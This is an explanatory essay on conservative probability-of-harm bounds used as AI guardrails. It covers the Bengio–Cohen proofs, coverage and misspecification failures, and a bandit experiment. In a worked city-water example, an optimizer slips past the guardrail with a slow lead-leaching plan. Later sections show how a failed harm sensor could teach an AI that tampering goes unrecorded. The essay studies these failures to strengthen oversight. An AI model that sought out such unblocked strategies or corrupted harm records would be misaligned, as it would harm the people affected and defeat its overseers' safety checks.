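# Conservative harm guarantees when no considered meaning of harm is the right one

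## What a conservative bound on harm promises

A conservative harm guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's action will do harm. Its designers calculate this limit from the most pessimistic view they still find plausible. The approach comes from AI safety and was developed because automatic safety checks need some definition of harm to work with, but nobody has defined harm exactly.

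Designers who take this approach use many definitions of harm. Each definition, called an interpretation, is precise enough to give every outcome or action a verdict or a probability of harm. The system's hypothesis set contains all the interpretations it considers, often paired with theories of how the world works. Before the system acts, a guardrail estimates the action's risk of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A cautious guardrail uses the estimate from the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis, which is called the conservative bound. If the bound is 3%, the real risk should be 3% or less.

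The "should" depends on at least one of the interpretations capturing the real harm. Most of the difficulty sits there.

### Why harm has no agreed definition

Philosophers have tried many definitions of harm, and each has met counterexamples. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

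On the most widely discussed account, the comparative one, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. If a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a nearby rebel group would have killed everyone in it, this account implies that the bombing did the refugees no harm, because they would have died anyway. That is hard to believe. On rival accounts, an event is harmful if it causes a state that is bad in itself, so the bombing does count as harm. But as Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm*, someone then has to choose a level of wellbeing below which states count as bad, and no event that leaves a person above that level can count as harm. For example, swindling a billionaire out of half their fortune would presumably not count.

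Beckers and colleagues define harm for use in autonomous systems. They give each outcome a utility (a number for how good it is for the person) and set a default utility, roughly what the person could normally expect. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. This definition handles the standard puzzles well, but much of the disagreement about harm becomes disagreement about which default to choose.

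In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan and, as is probable, caught the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a merit of their definition, because it shows that the dispute is about the default, the outcome used for comparison. This is less comforting for an engineer who needs a number, because each default gives a different interpretation of harm and the facts don't determine which one to use.

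The European Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the Commission acknowledged that stakeholders wanted the term defined.

### World model, specification and verifier

The conservative bound is part of a larger programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024). They argue that current testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They want AI developers to make a quantitative case that the risk is low enough and state its assumptions openly, as society already demands for aircraft and nuclear plants.

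The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modeller is unsure about. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. Formally, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system chooses actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

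So the guarantee is relative to both the model and the specification. This is tolerable for narrow jobs. Engineers routinely write specifications such as "the robot stays inside this region", and a DNA synthesiser can refuse to make certain listed pathogens. It is less tolerable for a general assistant that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, one with borderline cases that people dispute. They warn that an easily measured stand-in for harm may track it in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in. Halpern is one of their co-authors, and in an appendix they propose the default-based definition as a starting point, but concede that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

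The definition of a guaranteed-safe system accommodates the problem by allowing more than one specification. The system may use a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them, perhaps learned from data. The definition does not say what to do when the specifications disagree. The conservative bound provides a way to handle that disagreement.

### The most worried member of the committee

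The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that framework, had sketched an answer a few months earlier in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argued against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit them (learn the examples and miss the idea). Instead, he proposed that the AI consider every plausible interpretation of harm that human culture supports, perhaps after people have clarified in ordinary language what they care about. It should then refuse any action that some plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the AI will refuse every action which that hypothesis predicts will cause major harm, so the actions it allows are safe.

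*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories of the world fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member states the probability that a proposed action will do harm.

The highest answer is a valid upper limit as long as one member is right, because it is at least as large as that member's answer. This holds even if nobody ever finds out who was right. Averaging the answers, which amounts to a vote, can give too low a figure when the right member is in the minority. For example, if nine members answer 1% and the tenth, who has the correct theory, answers 60%, the average is 6.9%, which is too low by a factor of almost nine.

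If every hypothesis had a veto, a single implausible one could block every action, so the full method weights hypotheses by credibility. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its weight before the system sees the data, and ends with a posterior, its weight afterwards, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The guardrail considers only hypotheses whose posterior is high enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turn this into a formal bound, which holds with a stated probability provided that the true hypothesis had some prior weight. Bengio describes this condition as a "sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, which he wrote for a wider audience.

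If no interpretation of harm in the set is right, the highest risk estimate is only the highest of several mistaken ones. It may still exceed the real risk, but the argument that it must no longer holds. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the hypothesis set does not contain the truth. For harm, the bound requires coverage, meaning that the set contains an interpretation that captures the real harm and gives it enough weight for the guardrail to consult it. A coverage failure occurs when no consulted interpretation captures the real harm, and the bound then gives no guarantee about that harm.

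Bengio recognized a version of this danger. A neural network that approximates the posterior can include wrong hypotheses, which only makes the system too cautious, or get the weights slightly wrong, which more training can correct. The "really serious danger" is that it leaves out a hypothesis that deserves high weight, because the system can then be confidently wrong about harm. Such an omission is also hard to notice, since a hypothesis with almost no weight will not appear in samples drawn from the network. Bengio's main remedies are to search more widely among hypotheses and to have the AI learn the theories that people have already written down, so that it would miss only what people also miss. This is a real improvement for known harms, but it does little for a harm that no one has yet thought to describe.

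One commenter in *Bengio's alignment proposal*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, considers putting every conceivable interpretation of harm into the set. The commenter concludes that such an AI would be safe but completely useless, because every action is harmful under some definition. A bound is called vacuous if it forbids every useful action or equals the trivial limit of 1. A usable hypothesis set therefore has to leave some interpretations out, and its designer has to hope that the correct one is not among them.

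### A city's water

Suppose an AI optimizer is asked to cut a city's water costs. It searches many plans for the one that scores best on that goal. Its hypothesis set contains three interpretations of harm: acute poisoning, financial loss to residents, and breach of law. All three are plausible enough to consult, so the conservative bound for a plan is the highest of the three risks. The guardrail blocks any plan whose bound exceeds 5%.

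The search finds three plans worth considering. Plan A is a routine change in chemical dosing. Plan B is a cheaper treatment that makes the water slightly corrosive, so it slowly leaches lead from old pipes. Plan C is an even cheaper treatment that may poison people immediately.

| Plan | Value | Acute poisoning | Financial loss | Breach of law | Conservative bound | Guardrail | Real risk of harm |
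|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine dosing change | 10 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% | passes | 1% |
| B: slow lead leaching | 30 | 2% | 1% | 3% | 3% | passes | 70% |
| C: immediate poisoning | 35 | 40% | – | – | at least 40% | blocks | at least 40% |

One interpretation is enough for the guardrail to block Plan C, regardless of the other two figures. The AI then picks B from the remaining plans because 30 is higher than 10. The bound on B was 3%, but the real risk is 70%.

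The method worked as designed, and each of the three figures for Plan B is correct under its own interpretation of harm. Few people will fall ill on the day, bills will go down, and the city's rules (let us say) require the water to be tested as it leaves the plant, before it reaches the pipes where the lead gets in. But none of the three interpretations covers the harm to children from drinking a little lead every day for ten years.

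The set also lacks the right meaning of harm when the guardrail assesses plan A, but the bound of 2% is still above the real risk of 1%, so a coverage failure does not make every bound false. An incomplete set can give correct bounds for many ordinary plans, and a record of such bounds is weak evidence about a plan for which the missing meaning matters.

The AI's choice of Plan B was not just bad luck. Like the forbidden Plan C, Plan B saves money on treatment by letting something toxic into the water, but it does so slowly. A system that searches hard for value tends to choose the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the plan most like a forbidden one that the prohibition, as written, does not cover.

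### Wrong about the world, or wrong about what counts

A guardrail can underestimate the risk of Plan B in two quite different ways. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give a formula that pulls them apart. In a simple setting, where the system is in state $s$ and considers action $a$, the probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, P_{\text{harm}}(s').$$

The sum runs over the possible next states $s'$. The first factor is the probability the system assigns to the action leading to $s'$. The second is the probability that $s'$ counts as harm under an interpretation of harm.

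A gap in prediction is an error in the first factor. Suppose the water system has a fourth interpretation of harm, long-term poisoning, but its world model wrongly represents the city's old lead pipes as plastic. The model would forecast clean water, so the estimated risk would be low under all four interpretations, including the right one.

A gap in meaning is an error in the second factor. In the first version of the example, the world model correctly gives a probability of 70% to futures in which lead builds up in people's bodies. An interpretation that counted those futures as harm would return 70%. The acute-poisoning interpretation multiplies the probability of nearly all of them by zero. Its 2% comes from the few in which the lead comes loose in a sudden burst.

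Evidence affects the two gaps differently. Engineers who sample the tap water will soon find lead that the first system did not predict, and its posterior will shift towards theories that include lead pipes. The second system already predicted the lead, so each new sample confirms its forecasts without supplying the missing interpretation of harm. Data can help with meaning only if they carry information about harm itself. The method Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose does not require anyone to write down a safety constraint, but they say it does require a process that generates information about harm, and they leave building that process to future work.

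Several participants in the *Bengio's alignment proposal* discussion identified the same problem. One thought almost all the interesting work lay in deciding whether a hypothesis implies harm, and worried that researchers would spend their effort on the probabilistic inference instead. Another replied that the proposal does address this, since its goal is to learn a range of notions of a bad outcome alongside the range of predictive models, and to act cautiously with respect to both. That describes the goal fairly, but the range of notions still has to be right. The gap in meaning is the one at issue from here on.

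In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the newest statement of Bengio's programme, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that much remains open. They describe an AI trained only to estimate probabilities, which can then serve as a guardrail for other systems. They want it to have "semantic coverage", meaning that it should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically warrant doing so. This is close to coverage as defined above, but weaker because it concerns only the reading the designers had in mind. If the city's engineers write "no resident may be poisoned" and are thinking of people collapsing at the tap, a guardrail can interpret the rule as they intended and still let the lead through.

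The paper does not resolve whether the designers have picked the right harmful event, which it calls a very difficult normative question. It adds that an answer able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. The main theorem does not need such an answer, because it limits only the chance that training yields a predictor that is dangerous by the designers' chosen definition of harm. It measures danger with the ideal posterior, which may itself be mistaken about the world. Someone who wants to know whether the city's children will be safe also needs the definition to be right.

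## Where the proof needs the true meaning of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues posted their harm bound in August 2024 and revised it for a conference in 2025. In their proof, each hypothesis predicts what the system will observe and gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The data come from the true hypothesis, and its probability of harm is the real one. The theorems compare this unknown probability with a number that the system could calculate from the whole set of hypotheses, given enough computing power.

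The proof has a simple version for independent observations and a general version for any observations. Both use coverage more than once, and the easiest use to overlook comes after the algebra.

### Independent observations

The simple version assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. It also assumes that no two hypotheses make identical predictions and that the true one has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it exceeds that of every other hypothesis.

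For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies every hypothesis's posterior by the harm probability that the hypothesis gives. It picks the hypothesis with the highest product and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as the bound. Write $w^*$ and $h^*$ for the posterior and harm probability of the true hypothesis, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde h$ for those of the hypothesis the guardrail picks. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior,

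$$w^*\,\tilde h \;\ge\; \tilde w\,\tilde h \;\ge\; w^*\,h^*.$$

The left inequality holds because no hypothesis has more weight than the true one, and the right one holds because the guardrail picked the hypothesis with the highest product. Dividing both ends by $w^*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h^*$, so the real risk is no higher than the bound.

Every step of the proof needs coverage. A posterior is proportional to the prior, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero can never rank first, and the left inequality fails. The right inequality compares the top-ranked hypothesis with the true one, so the true one has to be among the candidates. The last step divides by $w^*$, so $w^*$ cannot be zero.

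The requirement that no two hypotheses make identical predictions rules out many disagreements about the meaning of harm. In the city water example, suppose two hypotheses share a correct model of the pipes and differ only in whether slow lead poisoning counts as harm. They predict the same tap samples, so no sample can change their relative weight. The hypothesis that counts lead has 1% of the weight and gives Plan B a risk of 70%, for a product of 0.007. The other has 99% of the weight and gives a risk of 3%, for a product of 0.0297. The guardrail uses the hypothesis with the larger product, so its bound is 3%. If the right meaning of harm includes lead poisoning, that bound is too low even though the right meaning is in the set, and collecting more data won't correct it.

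### Observations of any kind

Real systems rarely get independent data, because a system's actions affect the data it gets next. The general version drops the independence assumption and also allows hypotheses with identical predictions, but it holds only with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure the designer chooses to accept.

The proof follows the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior,

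$$W_t = \frac{1}{P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})},$$

where $i^*$ labels the true hypothesis and $Z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ observations. When the true hypothesis loses credibility, $W_t$ goes up. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that $W_t$ is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything seen so far, is never higher than its present value.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the system gives equal weight to the hypothesis that it is fair and to the hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time. $W$ starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior of the fair-coin hypothesis falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), about 36%, and $W$ rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), about 83%, and $W$ falls to 1.2. These outcomes are equally likely because the coin is fair, so the expected value of $W$ after the flip is still exactly 2.

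In general, Bayes' rule gives, for the next observation $z$,

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cdot \frac{\sum_j P(j \mid Z_{1:t})\,P_j(z \mid Z_{1:t})}{P_{i^*}(z \mid Z_{1:t})}.$$

The expected value is the sum over $z$ of the value at $z$ times the real probability of $z$. Because the data come from the true hypothesis, that probability is $P_{i^*}(z \mid Z_{1:t})$, which cancels the denominator. The remaining terms sum to at most $W_t$.

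This cancellation requires the exact true hypothesis, not just a good approximation. Suppose the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, so that both hypotheses are wrong. The expected value of $W$ for the fair-coin hypothesis after one toss is 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 2.48. $W$ tends to rise, and the proof no longer limits how far.

The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes it as the basis of most, if not all, methods for drawing conclusions that stay valid as data arrive. Under this inequality, a supermartingale that never goes below zero has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare $W_t$ to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more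 than a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying its price by 20, people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting, which is a contradiction.

Applied to $W_t$, the inequality implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \delta\,P(i^*) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The true hypothesis may lose weight, but its weight probably never falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its prior. This limit holds at every moment, so nobody has to know how much data is enough. No one can improve the limit in general. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true hypothesis and probability 1 under its only rival, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true hypothesis loses nearly all the weight that the limit allows and never regains it.

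To choose which hypotheses to consult, the guardrail ranks them by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. With posteriors of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, it keeps the first two. It drops the third because 6% is less than a tenth of the running total, 96%. The kept hypotheses form the credible set, written $I^\alpha$.

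A running total of weights never exceeds 1, so any hypothesis whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ belongs to the credible set. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, the true hypothesis therefore stays in the set at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest harm probability in the set must then be at least as high as the true one:

$$P(H_t = 1 \mid i^*, Z_{1:t}, x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H_t = 1 \mid i, Z_{1:t}, x_t),$$

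where $H_t = 1$ means that harm occurs and $x_t$ is the proposed action with its circumstances. This is the conservative bound. In the lead example, an $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 keeps both hypotheses in the set, and the bound on Plan B is 70%, as it should be.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't use the credible set. It is the highest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the division multiplies the product by 20,480, so the bound will often be far above 1 and therefore vacuous.

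### How small α has to be

With the same 1,024 hypotheses, $\delta P(i^*)$ is 0.05/1,024, so $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.000049. The guardrail has to include hypotheses that the evidence has made almost negligible, because one of them might be true. A small $\alpha$ also makes the guardrail reject a larger number of useful actions.

Cohen had developed the credible set earlier, for a system that learns to imitate a person. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true hypothesis. They add that programmers probably don't know the true hypothesis and will have to estimate its prior. Their toy example uses an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the person for help about 487 times per run and made no serious mistakes,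 but the person followed a rule that was among the hypotheses.

One way to make a set broad, which Cohen and colleagues suggest, is to include every program that runs fast enough and halve each program's prior for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program that captures the real harm takes 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of plain text, its prior is then only about $2^{-300}$.

| Prior of the true hypothesis | α must be below (for δ = 0.05) |
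|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.000049 |
| $2^{-300}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-92}$ |
| 0 | no possible value |

As long as the prior is positive, a worse prior only weakens the result. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020), which uses the same argument to estimate an unknown function, describes this weakening as smooth. In the last row the prior is zero, and the argument fails. $W_0$ would be 1 divided by 0, and $\alpha$ would have to be negative, but the definition of the credible set allows only values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore never applies, whatever the designer chooses. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the same ratio of prior to posterior for another problem and also starts from a prior that gives every candidate some weight.

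A designer can give the truth a prior of zero by accident. Suppose harm begins at some exact concentration of lead, and the designer spreads the prior evenly over all concentrations in a range. Every exact value, including the true one, then has a prior of zero. The theorems avoid this by requiring a countable set of hypotheses, such as a list of concentrations, but the true threshold may fall between two values on the list.

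### What the H in the theorem refers to

Suppose the city's guardrail combines a perfect model of the water system with the original three interpretations of harm. All three hypotheses predict the tap samples perfectly, so each meets the conditions that the algebra places on $i^*$. The theorem therefore applies to each hypothesis, with that hypothesis's meaning of harm in place of $H$. It correctly implies that Plan B's risks of acute poisoning, financial loss and breach of law are each at most 3%.

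Nothing in the proof connects $H$ to the children who drink the water. Only the assumption that one hypothesis gives the real probability of harm does that, and this is how coverage is used after the algebra. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues likewise assume the semantic coverage they need without proving it.

The theorem does tolerate one kind of error, an interpretation that overstates the real risk of every action, provided that its hypothesis predicts the data correctly and has enough prior weight. The bound is then at least as high as that interpretation's figure, which is at least as high as the real risk. For example, the city could count any lead above the natural background level as harm. The real threshold would then not have to be on the list, as long as a stricter one was. This helps when the designers can set limits on what the harm might be, but they first have to know that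 lead is a concern.

### Where the weight goes when the truth is missing

Bayesian learning still produces confident answers when no hypothesis is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular subset of the hypotheses. This subset contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is incorrect, and the posterior then need not converge.

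These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. For real probabilities $P(y)$ and predicted probabilities $Q(y)$,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions match reality and grows as they get worse. It is also the average amount each independent observation shifts the log of the weight ratio in favour of the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends Berk's result to much richer sets of hypotheses, though *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples where convergence to the closest hypothesis requires additional conditions.

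The closest hypothesis can also depend on what the system does. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a paper on economic learning, defines the closest hypotheses separately for each action. If the city only makes routine dosing changes, a model with lead pipes and a model with plastic ones may predict the samples equally well, but their predictions will differ once someone makes the water corrosive.

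Bengio, Cohen and colleagues remark that their consistency result for independent data can still hold when the true hypothesis is missing, if the hypotheses with the least relative entropy take its place. If a single wrong hypothesis is closest in this sense, it can replace the true one in the chain of inequalities above, and every step still works. But the proof then shows only that the bound is at least as high as the harm probability given by that wrong hypothesis, and no longer relates the bound to the real probability of harm.

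When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may not converge at all. In another example from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, a fair coin produces the data, but the system gives the fair-coin hypothesis a prior of zero. It splits its prior evenly between a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. Each toss moves the log of the ratio of their weights up or down by the same amount, so the log ratio takes a random walk. The posterior of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often and never converges.

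Yang and Zhu (2018) quantified this behaviour in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, which investigates why Bayesian methods give suspiciously high confidence in particular evolutionary trees. Suppose a coin is fair, but the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. One of these wrong hypotheses gets more than 99% of the weight in about 73% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, and in over 99% of datasets of a million tosses. When the hypotheses are 42% and 60%, the 60% hypothesis is further from the truth, but it still gets more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses.

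Such swings can move a guardrail's bound. Suppose the hypothesis of 60% heads gives an action a harm probability of 60%, and the hypothesis of 40% heads gives it 1%. Under the method for independent data, the bound drops from 60% to 1% whenever the first hypothesis has less than about 1.6% of the weight. The credible set keeps that hypothesis longer, but with an $\alpha$ of 0.000048 it too drops it once tails lead heads by 25. The lower limit on weight protects only the true hypothesis, not a wrong one that happens to be usefully pessimistic.

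### Harm that the data do not record

The divergence compares only predictions of what the system observes. If harm is not among the observations, the hypothesis closest to the data can still be badly wrong about harm.

Suppose the city's set contains only two hypotheses, with equal weight. The first counts lead poisoning as harm, but its chemistry is slightly wrong, so it predicts lead in 60% of tap samples after Plan B. The second correctly predicts 70% because its chemistry is perfect, but it counts only acute poisoning as harm. Each independent sample adds 0.022 on average to the natural logarithm of the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first's. After about 460 samples, the first hypothesis will typically have too little weight to be included even when $\alpha$ is as low as 0.000049. The guardrail then excludes the only hypothesis that counts the lead as harm, because of an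 error in that hypothesis's chemistry.

A designer can prevent this failure by pairing every interpretation of harm with every model of the world. Interpretations paired with the same model then keep their relative weights, whatever the data. The theorem still makes the strong assumption that one of the pairs is right about everything the system observes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this assumption among their open problems, and hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations.

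Bengio and colleagues allow for harm to be part of the data, in which case observing harm changes the posterior. They also allow for harm that nobody observes; a language model, for example, might then supply the harm probabilities, "perhaps unreliably". When they announced the result on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one of them agreed that the hard part is probably getting the posterior and the harm estimates at all. This might require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it really believes. The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is more modest than a formal proof of safety.

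### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Putting harm into the data creates a different difficulty, because the data contain only a record of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare a hypothesis in which $H_t = 1$ means that harm has occurred with one that differs only in taking $H_t = 1$ to mean that somebody or something has recorded harm. While the recording works properly, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

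If the recording fails, the data match the hypothesis about records. The hypothesis about real harm predicted harm that doesn't show up in the data, so its relative weight falls, "perhaps dramatically". Suppose a city installs a sensor to report each day whether the tap water contains a dangerous amount of lead. Each day has a 30% chance of being dangerous, but the sensor breaks and always reports that the water is safe. Each report multiplies the odds of the hypothesis about real harm by 0.7, relative to a rival that predicts the sensor will always report safe water. If the two start with equal weight and nothing else matters, 28 days of these reports are enough to push the right meaning of harm out of the credible set at an $\alpha$ of 0.000048.

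The theorem doesn't prevent this, because its protection covers the hypothesis that generates the data, which is the hypothesis about records once the sensor fails. More data make this worse, because an AI that could reach an unusual state where the sensor fails might learn that harm there never appears in the record.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the credible set will very probably contain both hypotheses until the first failure. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail may be able to block the first act of tampering. The remedy works only if the guardrail succeeds that first time and the right meaning is in the set from the start.

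### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Their agent had 10 arms and up to 25 turns. Ten yes-or-no features described each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to its average payout. The agent began by giving equal weight to all $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible lists. It preferred arms that it expected to pay well, but the bandit exploded and the episode ended if a payout exceeded a threshold, a rule the researchers added to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety.

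They ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails and risk thresholds. One guardrail used the credible set, one used the method for independent data, and one took a weighted average of the harm probabilities from all hypotheses. A fourth used the real probability of an explosion, which was unavailable to the others. If a guardrail rejected all ten arms, the episode ended.

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the credible-set guardrail used very few hypotheses and rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent had few explosions but earned little. In between, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$, even though the experiment violated two of the independent-data guardrail's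 assumptions.

A lax guardrail affected the agent's earnings differently in the two versions of the paper by Bengio and colleagues. In the version posted in August 2024, the explosion threshold was the average payout of the best arm in each episode, and an $\alpha$ near 1 led to such early explosions that the agent earned little. The revised version uses one explosion threshold for all episodes, close to what the best arm pays on average. There, a laxer guardrail let the agent earn more, until early explosions cut into its earnings at the highest risk threshold.

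Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action. An agent that takes 25 such risks has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A designer who wants a low risk over a whole task therefore needs a much lower threshold for each action.

The researchers also measured how often the credible-set bound was at least as high as the real risk. In this setting the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1{,}024\alpha$, which falls to zero when $\alpha$ reaches 1/1,024. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound succeeded much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of the successes came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a real risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually made the bound too low, so a high average success rate can hide failures on the actions that matter most.

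The experiment does not test coverage. The researchers drew each hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered, so the truth was always in the set, with a known prior. The hypotheses disagreed only about payouts, and all used the same correct definition of harm, a payout above the threshold. A test of coverage would need to generate payouts by a rule outside the set, or give the agent a definition of harm that missed some explosions.

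## Choosing which meanings of harm to include

The designers of the exploding bandit could give their agent the right definition of harm because they had invented the harm themselves. Anyone building a guardrail for a real system has to find interpretations elsewhere. The options range from a hand-written list to every hypothesis a computer can express. With a broader set, the designer needs less foresight but has more difficulty finding out what the set contains.

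### Writing a list

The most direct method is to write down the harms. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. Each rule can have whatever mathematical form suits it, such as a limit on a probability or a condition that must hold throughout a journey.

Anyone can read such a list, argue about its items and predict what the guardrail will block. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of safety specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They put hand-written rules for a few limited properties at level 3, one level above a natural-language rule that an opaque AI model interprets, and comprehensive hand-written rules at level 6. Level 7 is a specification of everything people might want in every context, which nobody knows how to write.

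A list can fail by leaving out a harm, as the city's list of three did. It can also name the right harm too narrowly. Plan B complies with a rule against "lead above the legal limit in water leaving the plant", because the lead enters the water later, in the pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them give different results. A current language model would very probably mention lead pipes if an engineer asked it what could go wrong with corrosive water. But comparing two specifications cannot reveal a harm that both omit.

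### Defining harm in general terms

A formal definition can cover harms that nobody has listed, because it depends only on whether someone ends up worse off. In *Counterfactual harm*, the expected harm of an action $a$ is, in simplified notation,

$$\text{harm}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a\}\big].$$

Here $U_a$ measures how well off a person is after the action, and $U_{\bar a}$ measures how well off they would have been after a default action $\bar a$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. Because of the maximum, a benefit to one person cannot cancel a harm to another.

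Suppose half the people with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. But if the default is no treatment, the first has an expected harm of zero and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered on their own. Doctors prefer the first treatment, but an interpretation of harm that uses only survival rates would rate the two as equally harmful.

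Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so these figures depend on a causal model as well as on data. The survival rates alone are consistent with an expected harm of anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. If doctors record only survival, two causal models can therefore make the same predictions about every observation but imply different amounts of harm. Treating more patients then never changes the models' relative weights.

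The definition also depends on the default action. As an objection, Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero by definition. Similarly, if the city's default is the cheapest lawful treatment, Plan B might be the default, and its harm would then also be zero.

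Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem by using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. The modeller still has to decide which alternatives were possible. In one of their examples, Bob's self-driving car is on course to hit a stationary car within 8 seconds, but Bob may need 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. If the model includes only hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not expect there to be one correct model in general, and they give no recipe for choosing the default.

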